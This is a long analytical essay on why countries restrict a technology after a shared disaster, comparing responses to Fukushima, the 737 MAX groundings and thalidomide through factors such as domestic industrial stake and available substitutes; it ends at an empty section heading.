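# What predicts whether a country restricts a technology after a shared disaster

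## The question and the evidence that bears on it

On 11 March 2011, the strongest earthquake on record in Japan sent a tsunami over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The water knocked out the backup generators that kept the reactors cool, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Over several days, television audiences around the world watched hydrogen explosions tear open the reactor buildings. By July, Germany's parliament had voted to close every reactor in the country by the end of 2022. Britain and France, which had the same information at the same time, kept their reactors running, and Britain continued planning new ones.

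A shared disaster is an accident or scandal, such as Fukushima, that many governments learn of at once and that concerns a technology they all use, make or could adopt. Some governments respond with a restriction, meaning a binding limit on building, selling or using the technology, such as a ban, a phase-out, a moratorium or a grounding. Others only order a safety review or accept a voluntary pledge from industry, and some change nothing. Why governments respond differently is an old question in energy policy. Müller and Thurner (2017), in *Nuclear Energy in Western Europe*, ask it about nuclear power, and also ask why some of the decisions last while governments reverse others. The question of why responses differ also applies to technologies that governments have hardly begun to regulate, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

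### Why a shared disaster helps

It is usually hard to say why one country restricts a technology and its neighbour does not, because each is reacting to its own accidents and scandals. After a shared disaster, both are reacting to the same event. If Germany and France responded differently to the same meltdown in the same months, the meltdown cannot explain the difference. Either something about the two countries differed, or one of them felt more exposed to that kind of accident.

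The simplest explanation is that countries restrict a technology when they are more exposed to its dangers, which would make most of the politics irrelevant. A country with old reactors on an earthquake-prone coast, for example, has more to worry about than one without. *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017), a report by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an OECD body that promotes cooperation on nuclear power, gives this explanation some support. It found that public distrust rose across East and Southeast Asia, the regions nearest the accident. Chile also reconsidered its nuclear ambitions because of its own earthquakes.

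But some countries don't fit the pattern. Armenia is in an earthquake zone and runs a reactor with no primary containment structure, the shell meant to hold in radioactive material, yet it extended that reactor's life by ten years. Turkey continued with its first nuclear plant despite the regional earthquake hazard. Germany permanently closed eight reactors, though it faces little risk from earthquakes and even less from tsunamis.

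Engineering findings do not separate the countries that closed reactors after the Fukushima accident from those that kept them. These findings are better evidence of reactor safety than a list of fault lines. The European Union put all its reactors through common "stress tests", and Switzerland and Ukraine joined in. Plant operators assessed how their reactors would cope with extreme floods and earthquakes, national safety authorities checked the assessments, and multinational teams reviewed the authorities' work. Most plants needed improvements, but NEA reports that no reactor had to go offline for safety reasons. Taiwan's regulator reached a similar conclusion about the country's six operating reactors, and a European peer review supported it in 2013, yet the government kept its plan to close all six.

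How exposed people *felt* is a separate question from how exposed they were. Asan Institute's *Europe's responses to Fukushima* notes that many observers thought the accident more damaging to the nuclear industry than Chernobyl, mostly because it happened in a very advanced country. People in Paris could reach that conclusion as easily as people in Berlin. If it influenced one government and not the other, the explanation must involve public opinion and political parties, which are also national conditions.

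Fukushima is still not a clean experiment. Few countries have reactors, and governments watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. In 2011, the recession that followed the financial crisis was also still holding back investment, and cheap natural gas was undercutting nuclear plants in the United States. Those pressures were international too, but Müller and Thurner point out that such drivers affect countries to varying degrees depending on context.

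### What a focusing event explains

Political scientists call a shock like Fukushima a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely known event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon's work on how the United States Congress takes up some problems and ignores others. Kingdon used it loosely, to cover disasters, powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, limited it to disasters.

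*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) defines a *potential* focusing event, as Birkland has since the 1990s, as one that is rare, does harm, affects a particular place or community of interest, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will draw until afterwards. Fukushima clearly meets the definition. It drove more than 150,000 people from their homes and the world watched it live, although the NEA study attributes no deaths to radiation (the earthquake and tsunami killed over 18,000).

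In Kingdon's account, the problems people worry about, the policies somebody has already worked out, and the political mood develop more or less separately. Change becomes possible when all three come together, which he calls a window of opportunity. A disaster supplies only the problem, not a worked-out policy or a government that wants one. People who already had a proposal rush to present it as a response to the disaster while the public is paying attention, and those who would lose by it try to slow things down until its drawbacks become clear. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) describes how groups try to widen or contain an issue after an event, and finds that this contest varies a good deal with the type of event and how the interested groups are organised.

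A focusing event explains why a problem gets attention, but not what policymakers decide to do about it. Birkland writes that there is "no guarantee" that an event will change policy at all, though it can break a deadlock or speed up a trend. His cases support this. Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but conservatives had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is reputed to have killed the American nuclear industry, but Birkland cites earlier research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones which found that the civilian nuclear option was effectively dead by 1974. The industry argued that Three Mile Island was a success because the backup safety systems had worked.

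Birkland also uses the 2019 paper to revise his earlier assumption that a disaster clarifies what went wrong and so narrows the argument. He now thinks a large event often becomes a symbol that each side can fill with its own meaning, and he mentions Fukushima as an accident from which different countries drew different conclusions. His case studies are American, so they cannot show which countries will draw which conclusion, but they give a good reason to look for the answer in what each country already had in place before the disaster.

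### Where each country landed

Responses to a shared disaster can be put on a rough scale of four steps:

1. Review only: the government checks safety and carries on.
2. Tighter safety rules: the technology stays, but operators must meet new requirements.
3. Freeze on new building: existing plants run, and the government approves no new ones.
4. Dated phase-out or ban: the technology must stop by a set date, or may not start.

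Only the third and fourth steps count as restrictions. A step for "did nothing" is unnecessary, at least for NEA members with reactors, because NEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant Accident* reports that all of them took early action to confirm that their plants were safe.

The table lists the first responses of twelve governments, mostly from 2011 and 2012, as the NEA's 2017 study describes them. Their placement on the scale is an interpretation of that record.

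| Country | Policy before March 2011 | First response | Step on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Phase-out law of 2002, relaxed in December 2010 | Closed eight reactors for good and set 2022 as the end date for the other nine (May to July 2011) | Dated phase-out |
| Italy | No working reactors; plan to start building by 2013 | Voters rejected a return to nuclear power in a referendum (June 2011) | Ban |
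| Taiwan | Six reactors running, two under construction, more under consideration | Plan to close all six at 40 years of age, between 2018 and 2025 (November 2011) | Dated phase-out |
| Belgium | Phase-out law of 2003; promise of ten more years for three reactors, never put into law | Put the promise on hold (2011), then granted the ten years to one reactor (July 2012) | Dated phase-out |
| Switzerland | Proposals for three replacement reactors | Suspended approvals within three days, later cancelled them; cabinet proposed closing all five reactors at 50 years | Freeze on new building |
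| China | Rapid expansion | Stopped approving reactors at once; resumed in late 2012 under stricter rules | Freeze on new building, temporary |
| Japan | Plan to get about half of electricity from nuclear power by 2030 | Reactors went offline one by one; government proposed a complete exit; new regulator (2012) and rules (2013) | Tighter safety rules |
| France | About three-quarters of electricity from nuclear power | Reviewed all nuclear sites; safety authorities proposed new requirements | Tighter safety rules |
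| South Korea | Plan to expand | Inspected all plants, began upgrades worth about $1 billion, made the regulator more independent; kept the plan | Tighter safety rules |
| United States | Longer licences for old reactors, a few new ones planned | Regulator found the fleet safe to run, then ordered upgrades by the end of 2016 | Tighter safety rules |
| Britain | Steady government support since 2006 | Took part in the EU stress tests; kept its plans for new reactors | Review only |
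| Sweden | Law of 2010 allowing replacement reactors | Ordered a review; declined to reconsider the law | Review only |

Some of these placings are arguable, especially Japan's, because it formally only tightened its rules but in practice had a moratorium. Its government announced the most sweeping exit of all but never put it into effect. The safety rules that did bind operators were so demanding that nearly the whole fleet sat idle for years, and in March 2015 utilities gave up on five old reactors because the upgrades would not be profitable. The bottom two steps are also hard to tell apart in Europe, where the stress tests led to improvements at most plants, at an estimated cost of about €190 million per reactor.

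The twelve countries were picked for contrast, so they also make policy change look more common than it was. According to the NEA study, most countries with nuclear power did not change their policy.

### What the accident caused and what was coming anyway

A decision made after a disaster may have other causes, so the NEA study tries to identify which decisions resulted from the accident. Its drafters, Robert Vance and David Henderson, went country by country through news reports, press releases and government submissions over about six years, and compared forecasts of nuclear capacity made before and after the accident. They relied on judgement and used no statistical test. The agency has some interest in finding that the accident mattered little, because its mission includes helping its members develop nuclear energy, but it is careful about evidence on both sides.

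Several apparent effects of the Fukushima accident had other causes. Mexico dropped plans for as many as ten new reactors in November 2011, eight months after the accident. The study attributes this mainly to the discovery of large gas reserves in the Gulf of Mexico. American utilities announced 17 reactor closures after 2011 and mostly blamed market prices. Vietnam cancelled its programme in 2016, citing cheaper coal and slower growth in demand for electricity. The upper forecast of world nuclear capacity in 2035 also fell, from 782 gigawatts in the 2009 edition to about 679 in the 2014 edition (a large reactor supplies roughly one gigawatt). The study does not attribute this drop to any single cause.

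World Energy Council's *World energy perspective* (2012) lists only Germany, Switzerland and Italy as European countries that had changed policy a year after the accident. The NEA study adds Belgium. The two differ on what counts as a change, because Belgium had had a phase-out law since 2003 and the accident only stopped the government from softening it.

The study's general finding is that countries committed to nuclear power stayed committed, and countries with phase-out plans accelerated them. It calls the effect on Germany "only an issue of timing", since nobody there was planning new reactors. This seems too dismissive, because a phase-out is a matter of timing, and the accident took away the 12 extra years, on average, that the 2010 amendment had given German reactors. Germany and Belgium had both just relaxed their phase-outs when the disaster struck, so a forecaster who looked at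 each country's latest decision instead of its older law would have got both wrong.

Prior policy also fails to predict what happened in Italy, Taiwan and Switzerland, which were all preparing to build or replace reactors. Even where it predicts well, it explains only part of the outcome, because something caused the earlier policy. If a strong anti-nuclear movement won a phase-out law in 2002 and defended it in 2011, the movement explains both events, and the law only reflects how strong the movement was.

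### Five candidate explanations

Five factors recur in attempts to explain the differences. Each comes with an expected direction.

- Domestic stake is what a country's firms, workers and treasury would lose from a restriction, and the larger it is, the less likely the restriction.
- Substitutes are other ways of getting what the technology provides, at a cost that users and governments will bear, and a restriction is more likely where they exist.
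- Organised opposition means movements, groups and parties that were against the technology before the disaster, and the stronger they are, the more likely a restriction.
- Veto points are stages such as an upper house, a court or a referendum at which a policy can fail, and they protect the default, meaning whatever happens if nobody decides: the technology carries on if its licences continue, and stops if they lapse.
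- Electoral timing is how soon after the disaster the people who decide must face voters, and an early election makes a restriction more likely if the public has turned against the technology.

In any one country, it is hard to separate the effect of having a large nuclear industry to protect from the effect of having no quick replacement for its power. France draws about 75% of its electricity from an industry that employs about 200,000 people, so both factors were present, and either alone would predict what France did. Kuwait, by contrast, had no reactors in operation and no nuclear power industry to protect, and it abandoned plans for four reactors after the accident.

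## How much the country's own industry stands to lose

Kuwait had less to lose by giving up nuclear power than France did, because Kuwait only had to abandon a plan and France would have had to close an industry. If that explains why the two governments acted differently, governments should generally be slower to restrict a technology, and choose milder measures, when their countries have more to lose. French nuclear power is the usual example. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and the drug laws that followed the thalidomide scandal are in some ways better tests, because airlines could do without one type of aircraft, and patients without one sedative, much more easily than France could do without most of its electricity.

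### How a stake turns into influence

A restriction usually has many small winners and a few large losers. When a government closes a reactor, millions of people become slightly safer, but hardly any of them would write to a minister about it. The operator loses a working plant and its employees lose their jobs. They know the closure hurts them, they probably already have a trade association and a union, and they will still be arguing about it after newspapers stop covering it.

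Domestic companies also tend to know the officials who decide. Japan before Fukushima is an extreme example. The Asan Institute notes that the nuclear safety agency answered to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for promoting the industry. Most members of the committee that oversaw an earthquake assessment at Fukushima Daiichi came from universities, which depended heavily on the industry for funding.

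In the United States, people move between regulators and the industry they regulate. Ali Bahrami headed safety at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when the 737 MAX crashed. He had returned to the agency in 2017 after four years at the trade association that represents Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote that report, which the committee's Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Bahrami's career is a sign of how easily Boeing could reach the FAA. When the company's vice-president for safety asked for a few minutes of his time in January 2019, he offered to talk the next day. His career does not prove that he favoured Boeing, and he was away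 from the FAA for most of the aircraft's certification.

Regulators also depend on companies for information, so a regulator may have to ask the company it might restrict whether the restriction is necessary. The FAA allowed Boeing engineers to certify their own aircraft, as the Los Angeles Times (2019) noted after the second crash. Medicine has had the same problem. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2022) describes a dispute over whether a hormone pregnancy test caused birth defects as a power struggle between two sides with very unequal access to medical knowledge.

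Finally, someone has to explain why the disaster does not call for a restriction at home. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, sorts the explanations that experts and journalists gave after Fukushima into four defences:

- **Nothing really failed.** The American Nuclear Society suggested that the plant "could actually be considered a 'success'", because the tsunami was larger than anything its designers had planned for.
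- **It was a different kind of plant, or country.** A British civil servant wrote in an internal email that officials should present the events as "all part of the safety processes of this 1960's reactor".
- **People broke the rules.** Press reports described how the plant's operator had covered up safety breaches for years, which suggested that the safety calculations would have held if people had behaved.
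- **Experts have found the mistake and are fixing it.** American and European regulators promised reviews, and the American one began to give more weight to flooding.

Downer accepts some truth in each of these defences. He wants to explain why people still trust calculations of nuclear risk, so he doesn't compare countries or check whether governments with larger industries use the defences more. Germans could have used every one of them in 2011. The defences are better evidence of how an industry's allies argue than of whether their arguments work.

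The same arguments appeared between the two MAX crashes. According to the House committee, Bahrami and his colleagues told two senior congressmen in February 2019 that the first crash, in Indonesia, was a "one-off", and mostly blamed the pilots. Boeing was already working on a software fix, but the second aircraft crashed less than a month later.

### Making a technology and using it

A country can have a stake in making a technology or in using it. The United States made the 737 MAX, but China flew more MAX 8s, the main version, than any other country. An airline that has to park its MAXs can fly other planes at some expense. If it ends up buying Airbus aircraft instead, its own loss shrinks while Boeing's grows. A good substitute therefore reduces the losses of a restricted technology's users but increases those of its makers. This suggests that a stake in making a technology is a more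 stubborn obstacle to restricting it than a stake in using it. A country with a competing manufacturer might even gain from a restriction.

Whether the industry is growing also matters. A stagnant industry has plants and employees to protect but no new projects, so it would lose almost nothing from a freeze on new building and would be hurt only by a phase-out. That was roughly Germany's situation in 2011, when nobody there was planning new reactors. A growing industry has more to lose from a freeze, but some of the loss falls on workers it has not yet hired, who cannot lobby against it. China's nuclear industry was growing quickly in 2011. The government froze approvals at once despite the size of the industry's plans, then resumed them in late 2012, as those plans would have predicted.

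### France after Fukushima

France's nuclear industry employed about 200,000 people and supplied most of the country's electricity. Schneider's *France's great energy debate* reports that it also generated half of the European Union's nuclear electricity. Three state-backed organisations dominated the industry: the research body CEA, the reactor builder and fuel maker Areva, and the electricity company EDF. A closure would therefore have hurt the government's finances as well as a private company's.

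The industry was also central to the government's plans for exports. The magazine Elektor, in an article that appears to predate Fukushima, described President Nicolas Sarkozy as having full personal authority over the sector and wanting nuclear energy to drive industrial policy. It counted the powerful CGT union as part of the "nuclear family", so the workers' representatives were on the same side as the employers. France now earns over €3 billion a year from exporting electricity, according to *Nuclear Power in France*, a country profile by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

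Sarkozy's government did about what the factor predicts. It tightened safety rules and closed no plants. In 2011, regulators decided that even Fessenheim, the oldest plant, could run for another ten years with some upgrades. EDF could afford the new measures and keep its reactors, although France's audit court expected the company's investment in its existing plants, including the post-Fukushima work, to raise generating costs by 9.5% to 14.5%, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear power in France*.

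Jobs were part of France's public argument over nuclear power. The K1 Project's *France*, a Columbia University study, supports Sarkozy's view that the country could not withstand losing thousands of them. In November 2011, Sarkozy said that every French party had supported the nuclear effort and that it belonged to neither left nor right, adding, "it's France" (Energia.gr, *Sarkozy Defends Nuclear Industry Against Opposition Plans*, 2011).

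By then the parties no longer all agreed on nuclear power. François Hollande, the Socialist candidate for president, was promising to close about 20 reactors. He beat Sarkozy in May 2012 on a platform of cutting nuclear power from 75% to 50% of electricity by 2025 and closing Fessenheim during his first term, as Power Magazine reported. Parliament wrote the 50% target into law in July 2015 and capped nuclear capacity at 63.2 gigawatts. *Nuclear Power in France*, a blog summary by midtownblogger (2015), explains that EDF would have to close an older plant before opening the new reactor at Flamanville. The Senate had tried to remove the cap, but the lower house refused.

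France's cap on nuclear power fits poorly with the theory that a country is less likely to restrict a technology when its own industry has more to lose, because parliament imposed the cap on one of the largest nuclear industries in the world. However, the law mostly postponed the industry's losses. In 2019 the government gave itself until 2035 to meet the law's target for reducing nuclear power's share of electricity. It announced six new reactors in 2022 and dropped the target in 2023. The industry's influence may not explain the 2023 decision, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had by then made every European government worry about its energy supply.

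France would probably have kept its reactors in 2011 even if foreigners had built and owned all of them, because it had no quick replacement for their power.

### The 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A Lion Air aircraft of the same type had crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189. In both crashes, MCAS, a system that automatically pushes the nose down when it detects that the aircraft is climbing too steeply, pushed it down when it should not have. In the first days after the Ethiopian crash, nobody had yet established MCAS's role in it, but every regulator could see that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed shortly after takeoff.

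According to Quartz's *China has been building its aviation prowess for decades*, the regulator in the manufacturer's home country by convention decides whether to ground an aircraft, and others follow. This time, most large regulators acted before the American one.

| Date in March 2019 | Who acted | Stake in the MAX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 March | China, at 9 am local time, with effect from 6 pm | Largest user of the MAX 8; has a state-owned aircraft maker |
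| 11 March | Ethiopia and Indonesia | Users; the countries where the aircraft crashed |
| By 12 March | Britain, Australia, Singapore and others | Mostly users, or destinations for foreign airlines |
| 12 March, 19:00 UTC | European Union | Users; home of Airbus |
| 13 March, 19:09 UTC | United States | Home of Boeing; its airlines flew 74 of the 387 MAXs in service |

The dates are well documented. ch-aviation (2019), an airline data service, reproduced the Chinese notice, and EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019) is the European regulator's order. Flightradar24 (2019), a flight-tracking service, recorded the time of the American statement to the minute.

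The sequence of groundings suggests that a country's stake in making the aircraft delayed a grounding, but a stake in using it did not. China acted first even though its airlines flew 93 of the 339 MAX 8s then active, by ch-aviation's count, and had 355 domestic flights scheduled with them on the Monday of its order, according to Sito and Lee in *Aviation regulators of China, elsewhere ordered Boeing's 737 MAX 8 to stop*. Rivalry with Boeing might explain why China and the European Union moved quickly, but it cannot explain why Singapore and Australia did, because they have no airliner industry to promote.

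The FAA instead attributed its delay to a lack of data. On the evening of 12 March, it announced that its review gave "no basis" to ground the aircraft and that no foreign regulator had supplied data that would justify doing so. The next morning, Boeing asked for an urgent call. Bahrami later told the committee's staff that the company showed him the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft and said investigators had found a part at the crash site showing that the wing flaps were up. MCAS operates only with the flaps up. Bahrami walked to the acting administrator's office and told him to ground the fleet.

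If that account is right, the FAA changed its position within hours because of the evidence. EASA, by contrast, called its suspension a "precautionary measure". A regulator that waits for proof will act later than one that does not, regardless of who made the aircraft.

The FAA already had alarming data in December 2018, after the first crash, when its engineers estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unfixed. They assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if the system misfired, and still predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, or about one every two years. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime. It did this without needing proof that the MAX was safe, though it may have needed proof to ground it, and the proof it was waiting for came from Boeing.

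Another explanation is that the FAA was protecting its own reputation. It had certified the MAX in March 2017, and a draft internal review in February 2019 found that MCAS complied with all FAA rules. Grounding the aircraft would have meant admitting that something had gone wrong with that work. This motive is hard to separate from a country's stake in its own industry, because the main certifier is nearly always in the manufacturer's country. In 2013, the FAA grounded another Boeing model, the 787, after two battery fires, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply do what Boeing wants.

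The trade war with the United States might explain why China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, but most of the specialists who looked at the grounding itself disagreed. Experts in the South China Morning Post's *China's decision to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 driven by safety concerns* attributed it to safety, though they could not rule out an effect on the trade talks. Broderick and Dubois also rejected the trade explanation in *Boeing 737 MAX Groundings Break Protocol And New Ground*. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, however, told Daily Maverick that the MAX looked like "merely a pawn". Days before the crash, Boeing's chief executive had talked about Chinese aircraft purchases as part of a possible trade deal, and later in March China gave Airbus an order worth $35 billion.

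China's regulator gave its own reasons, noting that both aircraft were new and had crashed during takeoff, as Goh reported for Reuters. Chinese officials and pilots also complained that the Americans had been evasive about their safety questions since the Lion Air crash, according to the South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge*. The trade war could explain China's speed but not the American delay, which the theory has to account for.

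The American stake in Boeing probably contributed to that delay, which lasted only two days. Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Donald Trump to defend the aircraft, as Fortune (2019) reported, but the FAA grounded it anyway. Boeing recommended a suspension nine minutes before the FAA's announcement. By then it had little left to protect, because foreign airlines owned about four-fifths of the fleet and most of the largest markets had closed. If the United States alone had refused to ground the aircraft, only a minority would have kept flying. When a country sells a product mainly abroad, foreign governments can remove most of the benefit of refusing to restrict it at home. They could not have done this with French reactors, which supply French homes regardless of German policy.

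### Thalidomide and drug law

Thalidomide seems at first to fit the theory even better. Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, patented the sedative in 1954 and began selling it in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives figures of over 2,500 for West Germany and 17 for the United States, where the drug regulator, the FDA, had never approved it.

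The countries with fewer victims then changed their laws sooner. The United States, with very few victims, tightened its drug law in October 1962. Britain passed its Medicines Act in 1968. West Germany, home to the manufacturer and thousands of victims, passed its comprehensive law in 1976. According to *History*, the German drug regulator BfArM's account of itself, the country had no special licensing procedure for medicines until that law took effect in 1978. When thalidomide went on sale, companies only had to register their products.

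But Grünenthal's stake in thalidomide cannot explain a delay until 1976, because the drug had been off the German market since 1961. A ban on one product hurts one company, whose competitors may pick up its customers, while a law requiring tests of every new drug hurts the whole industry and gives companies a reason to fight it together. The relevant stake in the 1960s and 1970s was therefore the size of each country's drug industry, and by that measure the United States should have been slow too. *The environments of reproductive and birth defects research in the U.S. and West Germany* describes the two countries as similar in pharmaceutical production, though their rules differed sharply.

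The United States already had a drug bill before the Senate when thalidomide became news. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about its prices, and opponents had been weakening his proposals. Then, on 15 July 1962, *The Washington Post* ran a front-page story about Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had held up the application to sell the drug in the United States. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* says the story read as a European tragedy and an American triumph. But the company with the American licence had already sent 2.5 million pills to doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in supposed clinical trials, according to Medical News Today. Both houses of Congress passed the revived bill unanimously on 2 October, and President John F. Kennedy signed it eight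 days later.

This is close to the pattern Kingdon described, in which a disaster creates an opportunity to pass an existing proposal. The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and put clinical trials under much tighter control. It was not designed around thalidomide. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe thalidomide could still have reached the American market under the new rules. It adds that the FDA had been reviewing the drug and had not rejected it. The institute is generally hostile to drug regulation, but one would expect a mismatch between the disaster and the remedy if the remedy came first.

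The drug industry's stake did have some influence on the American law. Congress left out Kefauver's proposal to limit drug patents, which would have cut the companies' profits on successful drugs. The companies lost the argument about testing because the thalidomide scandal had made them vulnerable on it, but the scandal had no bearing on the dispute over prices.

### Cases that count against the factor

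Having little or no industry to lose may remove an obstacle to restricting a technology, but somebody still has to want the restriction. Turkey had no working reactors in 2011, but its government wanted its first nuclear plant and continued with the project.

Other countries restricted nuclear power although they depended on it. Taiwan's government planned to close all six working reactors, which a state-owned company ran. Taiwan had bought them from American suppliers, so it had a stake in using reactors but little stake in making them, and the case fits the distinction between these two kinds of stake.

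Belgium is harder to explain, because few countries had a larger stake in using nuclear power. In 2003, its parliament passed a law to close all seven of the country's reactors by 2025 and prohibit new ones, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nuclear power supplied more than half of Belgium's electricity, according to a 2009 International Energy Agency review cited in *The Quest to Phase-Out Belgium's Nuclear Power Systems* (Tsikata, 2012).

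This could still fit the theory. The operator, Electrabel, now belongs to the French group Engie, so foreign shareholders would bear part of the loss. The law also required little of the politicians who passed it. The first reactor was not due to close until 2015, and the plan made an exception if the country needed the plants for economic reasons, as The Electricity Forum's *Belgium To Phase Out Nuclear Power* reported. Parliament later amended the law several times to keep some reactors open. Elektor's *Nuclear Power in Belgium* claimed that "nobody believes" any of the official closing dates.

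Belgium passed the phase-out law despite its large stake in nuclear power, which is a reason to doubt that the stake explains the later delays. The law also had practical effects. It stayed in force after Fukushima, with an extension for only one reactor, and three of the seven reactors had closed by the time parliament repealed it in May 2025.

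## Whether there is something to use instead

Belgium's phase-out plan exempted reactors the country still needed. A government that closes a power station has to get the electricity from somewhere else or persuade people to use less. What it can restrict therefore depends partly on whether users can do without the technology, what replacing it would cost, and whether a rival industry would gain.

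If users can't do without the technology, a ban causes shortages, and voters will blame the government that imposed it. The government can still tighten safety rules, or promise a phase-out after its ministers expect to have left office, but it cannot shut the technology down right away.

Where a replacement exists, the government will care who is worse off because of it and whether they notice. People see the price of electricity on their bills, whereas extra deaths from air pollution appear only in statistics. A replacement can therefore do society a lot of harm at little risk to the politicians who choose it.

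A restriction tends to lack organised supporters unless a rival industry backs it. A company that sells the replacement may want the restriction even if the replacement does more harm than the original technology.

### Germany and Japan before the accident

*Comparing electricity transitions* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2016) follows nuclear, wind and solar power in Germany and Japan from 1970 onwards. It uses a most-similar-cases design, which compares two countries that are alike in as many relevant ways as possible but end up with different policies. Germany and Japan are both rich market economies that rebuilt after the Second World War, with hardly any oil or gas of their own. Both expanded nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Then Germany stopped building reactors and in 2002 passed a law to phase them out, while Japan kept building. What the countries had in common cannot explain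 that split, so the paper examines how they differed.

| | Germany | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity demand in the 1990s | Stagnant | Still growing |
| Share of electricity from domestic sources, counting nuclear as domestic | 75–90% | 20–45% |
| Coal jobs around 2000 | About 70,000 | About 1,300 |
| New reactors in the 1990s | None | 15 |
| Wind power in 2010, in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) | 38 | 4 |
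| Grid | Linked to the rest of Europe | Isolated, and split into ten largely separate networks |

Japan and Germany used similar amounts of electricity in 1970, but by 2010 Japan used almost 80% more. Nearly all the growth came from homes, businesses and public services, where Japanese consumption was catching up with that of other rich countries. Japan therefore needed new power stations in the 1990s and had little fuel of its own. Germany needed hardly any new power stations, and it had large coal reserves, neighbours to trade electricity with and, after the Cold War, better access to Russian gas, which looked like a safe source until the crisis of 2022.

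The German coal industry also had strong political support. It had received more than €150 billion in subsidies since 1980, and the Social Democrats, one of the country's main parties, represented its interests. Electricity demand was flat, so coal and nuclear plants were competing to supply the same steady load and could not both expand, especially if wind and solar power were also to grow. The Social Democrats therefore had an interest in agreeing when they formed a government in 1998 with the Greens, who wanted to end nuclear power. The law of 2002 prohibited new reactors and limited existing ones to an average life of 32 years. Coal then received its largest investment since post-war reconstruction, and the government continued to subsidise mining.

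The German nuclear industry was poorly placed to resist restrictions. With no new reactors to build at home, manufacturers were looking for other work, and Siemens sold its reactor business to the French company Framatome in 2001. That left the utilities to defend the existing plants largely by themselves. Japan's nuclear industry was still growing and had no strong coal or wind industry to compete with. By 2010 it included about 10,000 companies and 80,000 jobs.

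Cherp and colleagues argue that anti-nuclear feeling, which many accounts use to explain German policy, cannot explain why Germany and Japan differed, because it was strong in both countries. Japanese protesters blocked the siting of more than half of the country's planned reactors. German protests peaked in the 1970s, before the country had built most of its plants.

This is a fair argument against public feeling as a complete explanation, but it does not rule out organised opposition as a cause. The study did not test the effects of social movements and public opinion, which were outside its scope. German opponents also had a party in parliament from 1983 and in government from 1998, while Japanese opponents had no comparable party. The German party is half of the coalition in the study's own explanation.

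A comparison of two countries also cannot show which difference mattered most when all the differences favour the same outcome. Germany had flat demand, domestic coal, a growing wind industry, a connected grid and a stagnant nuclear industry all at once. The study explains the law of 2002 better than the response to Fukushima. Jewell, one of its authors, writes that the accident made the two countries' energy paths more similar, because both then had to replace ageing nuclear capacity.

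### What the closures cost

Japan had worse alternatives than Germany and lost much more nuclear power. According to Cherp and colleagues, its reactors generated 288 terawatt-hours in 2010, more than Germany got that year from nuclear power and all renewables combined. When the reactors went offline, Japan could not draw on a neighbour's grid and had to rely mainly on imported coal, oil and gas. Before the accident, the government expected those fuels to supply about 270 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its 2015 plan raised that to almost 600.

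A lack of substitutes does not always prevent restrictions. Japan had few alternatives to nuclear power, but safety rules and the need for local consent kept its reactors offline. The shortage of alternatives may have had more effect on how long the policy lasted. By 2014 the government was again planning for nuclear power to supply about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2030.

Germany's nuclear closures were easier to tolerate, at least for the people who decided on them. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), which used hourly power plant data and machine learning to estimate the phase-out's effects. It put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of that coming from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. *Nuclear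 Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cited the death estimate as evidence that the closures had killed thousands.

In the version published in a journal, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Even the top of that range is well below the earlier figure. They still conclude that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

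That conclusion depends on trusting the calculated risk of an accident, which Downer thinks people should be slower to do. It also depends on what one compares the closures with. Cherp and colleagues point out that the reactors Germany shut immediately after Fukushima had already run for about as long as the 2002 law would have allowed. Much less of the air pollution is a consequence of Fukushima if one compares the closures with that law instead of with the extensions the government granted in 2010.

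Few voters would have noticed most of this cost, because death certificates don't list the nuclear phase-out as a cause. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, an industry report on the 2019 version, notes that the closures raised electricity prices, which increased most producers' profits at consumers' expense. Although the substitute was bad for public health, it was politically easy for the German government to accept.

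### Pushers, draggers and the ozone layer

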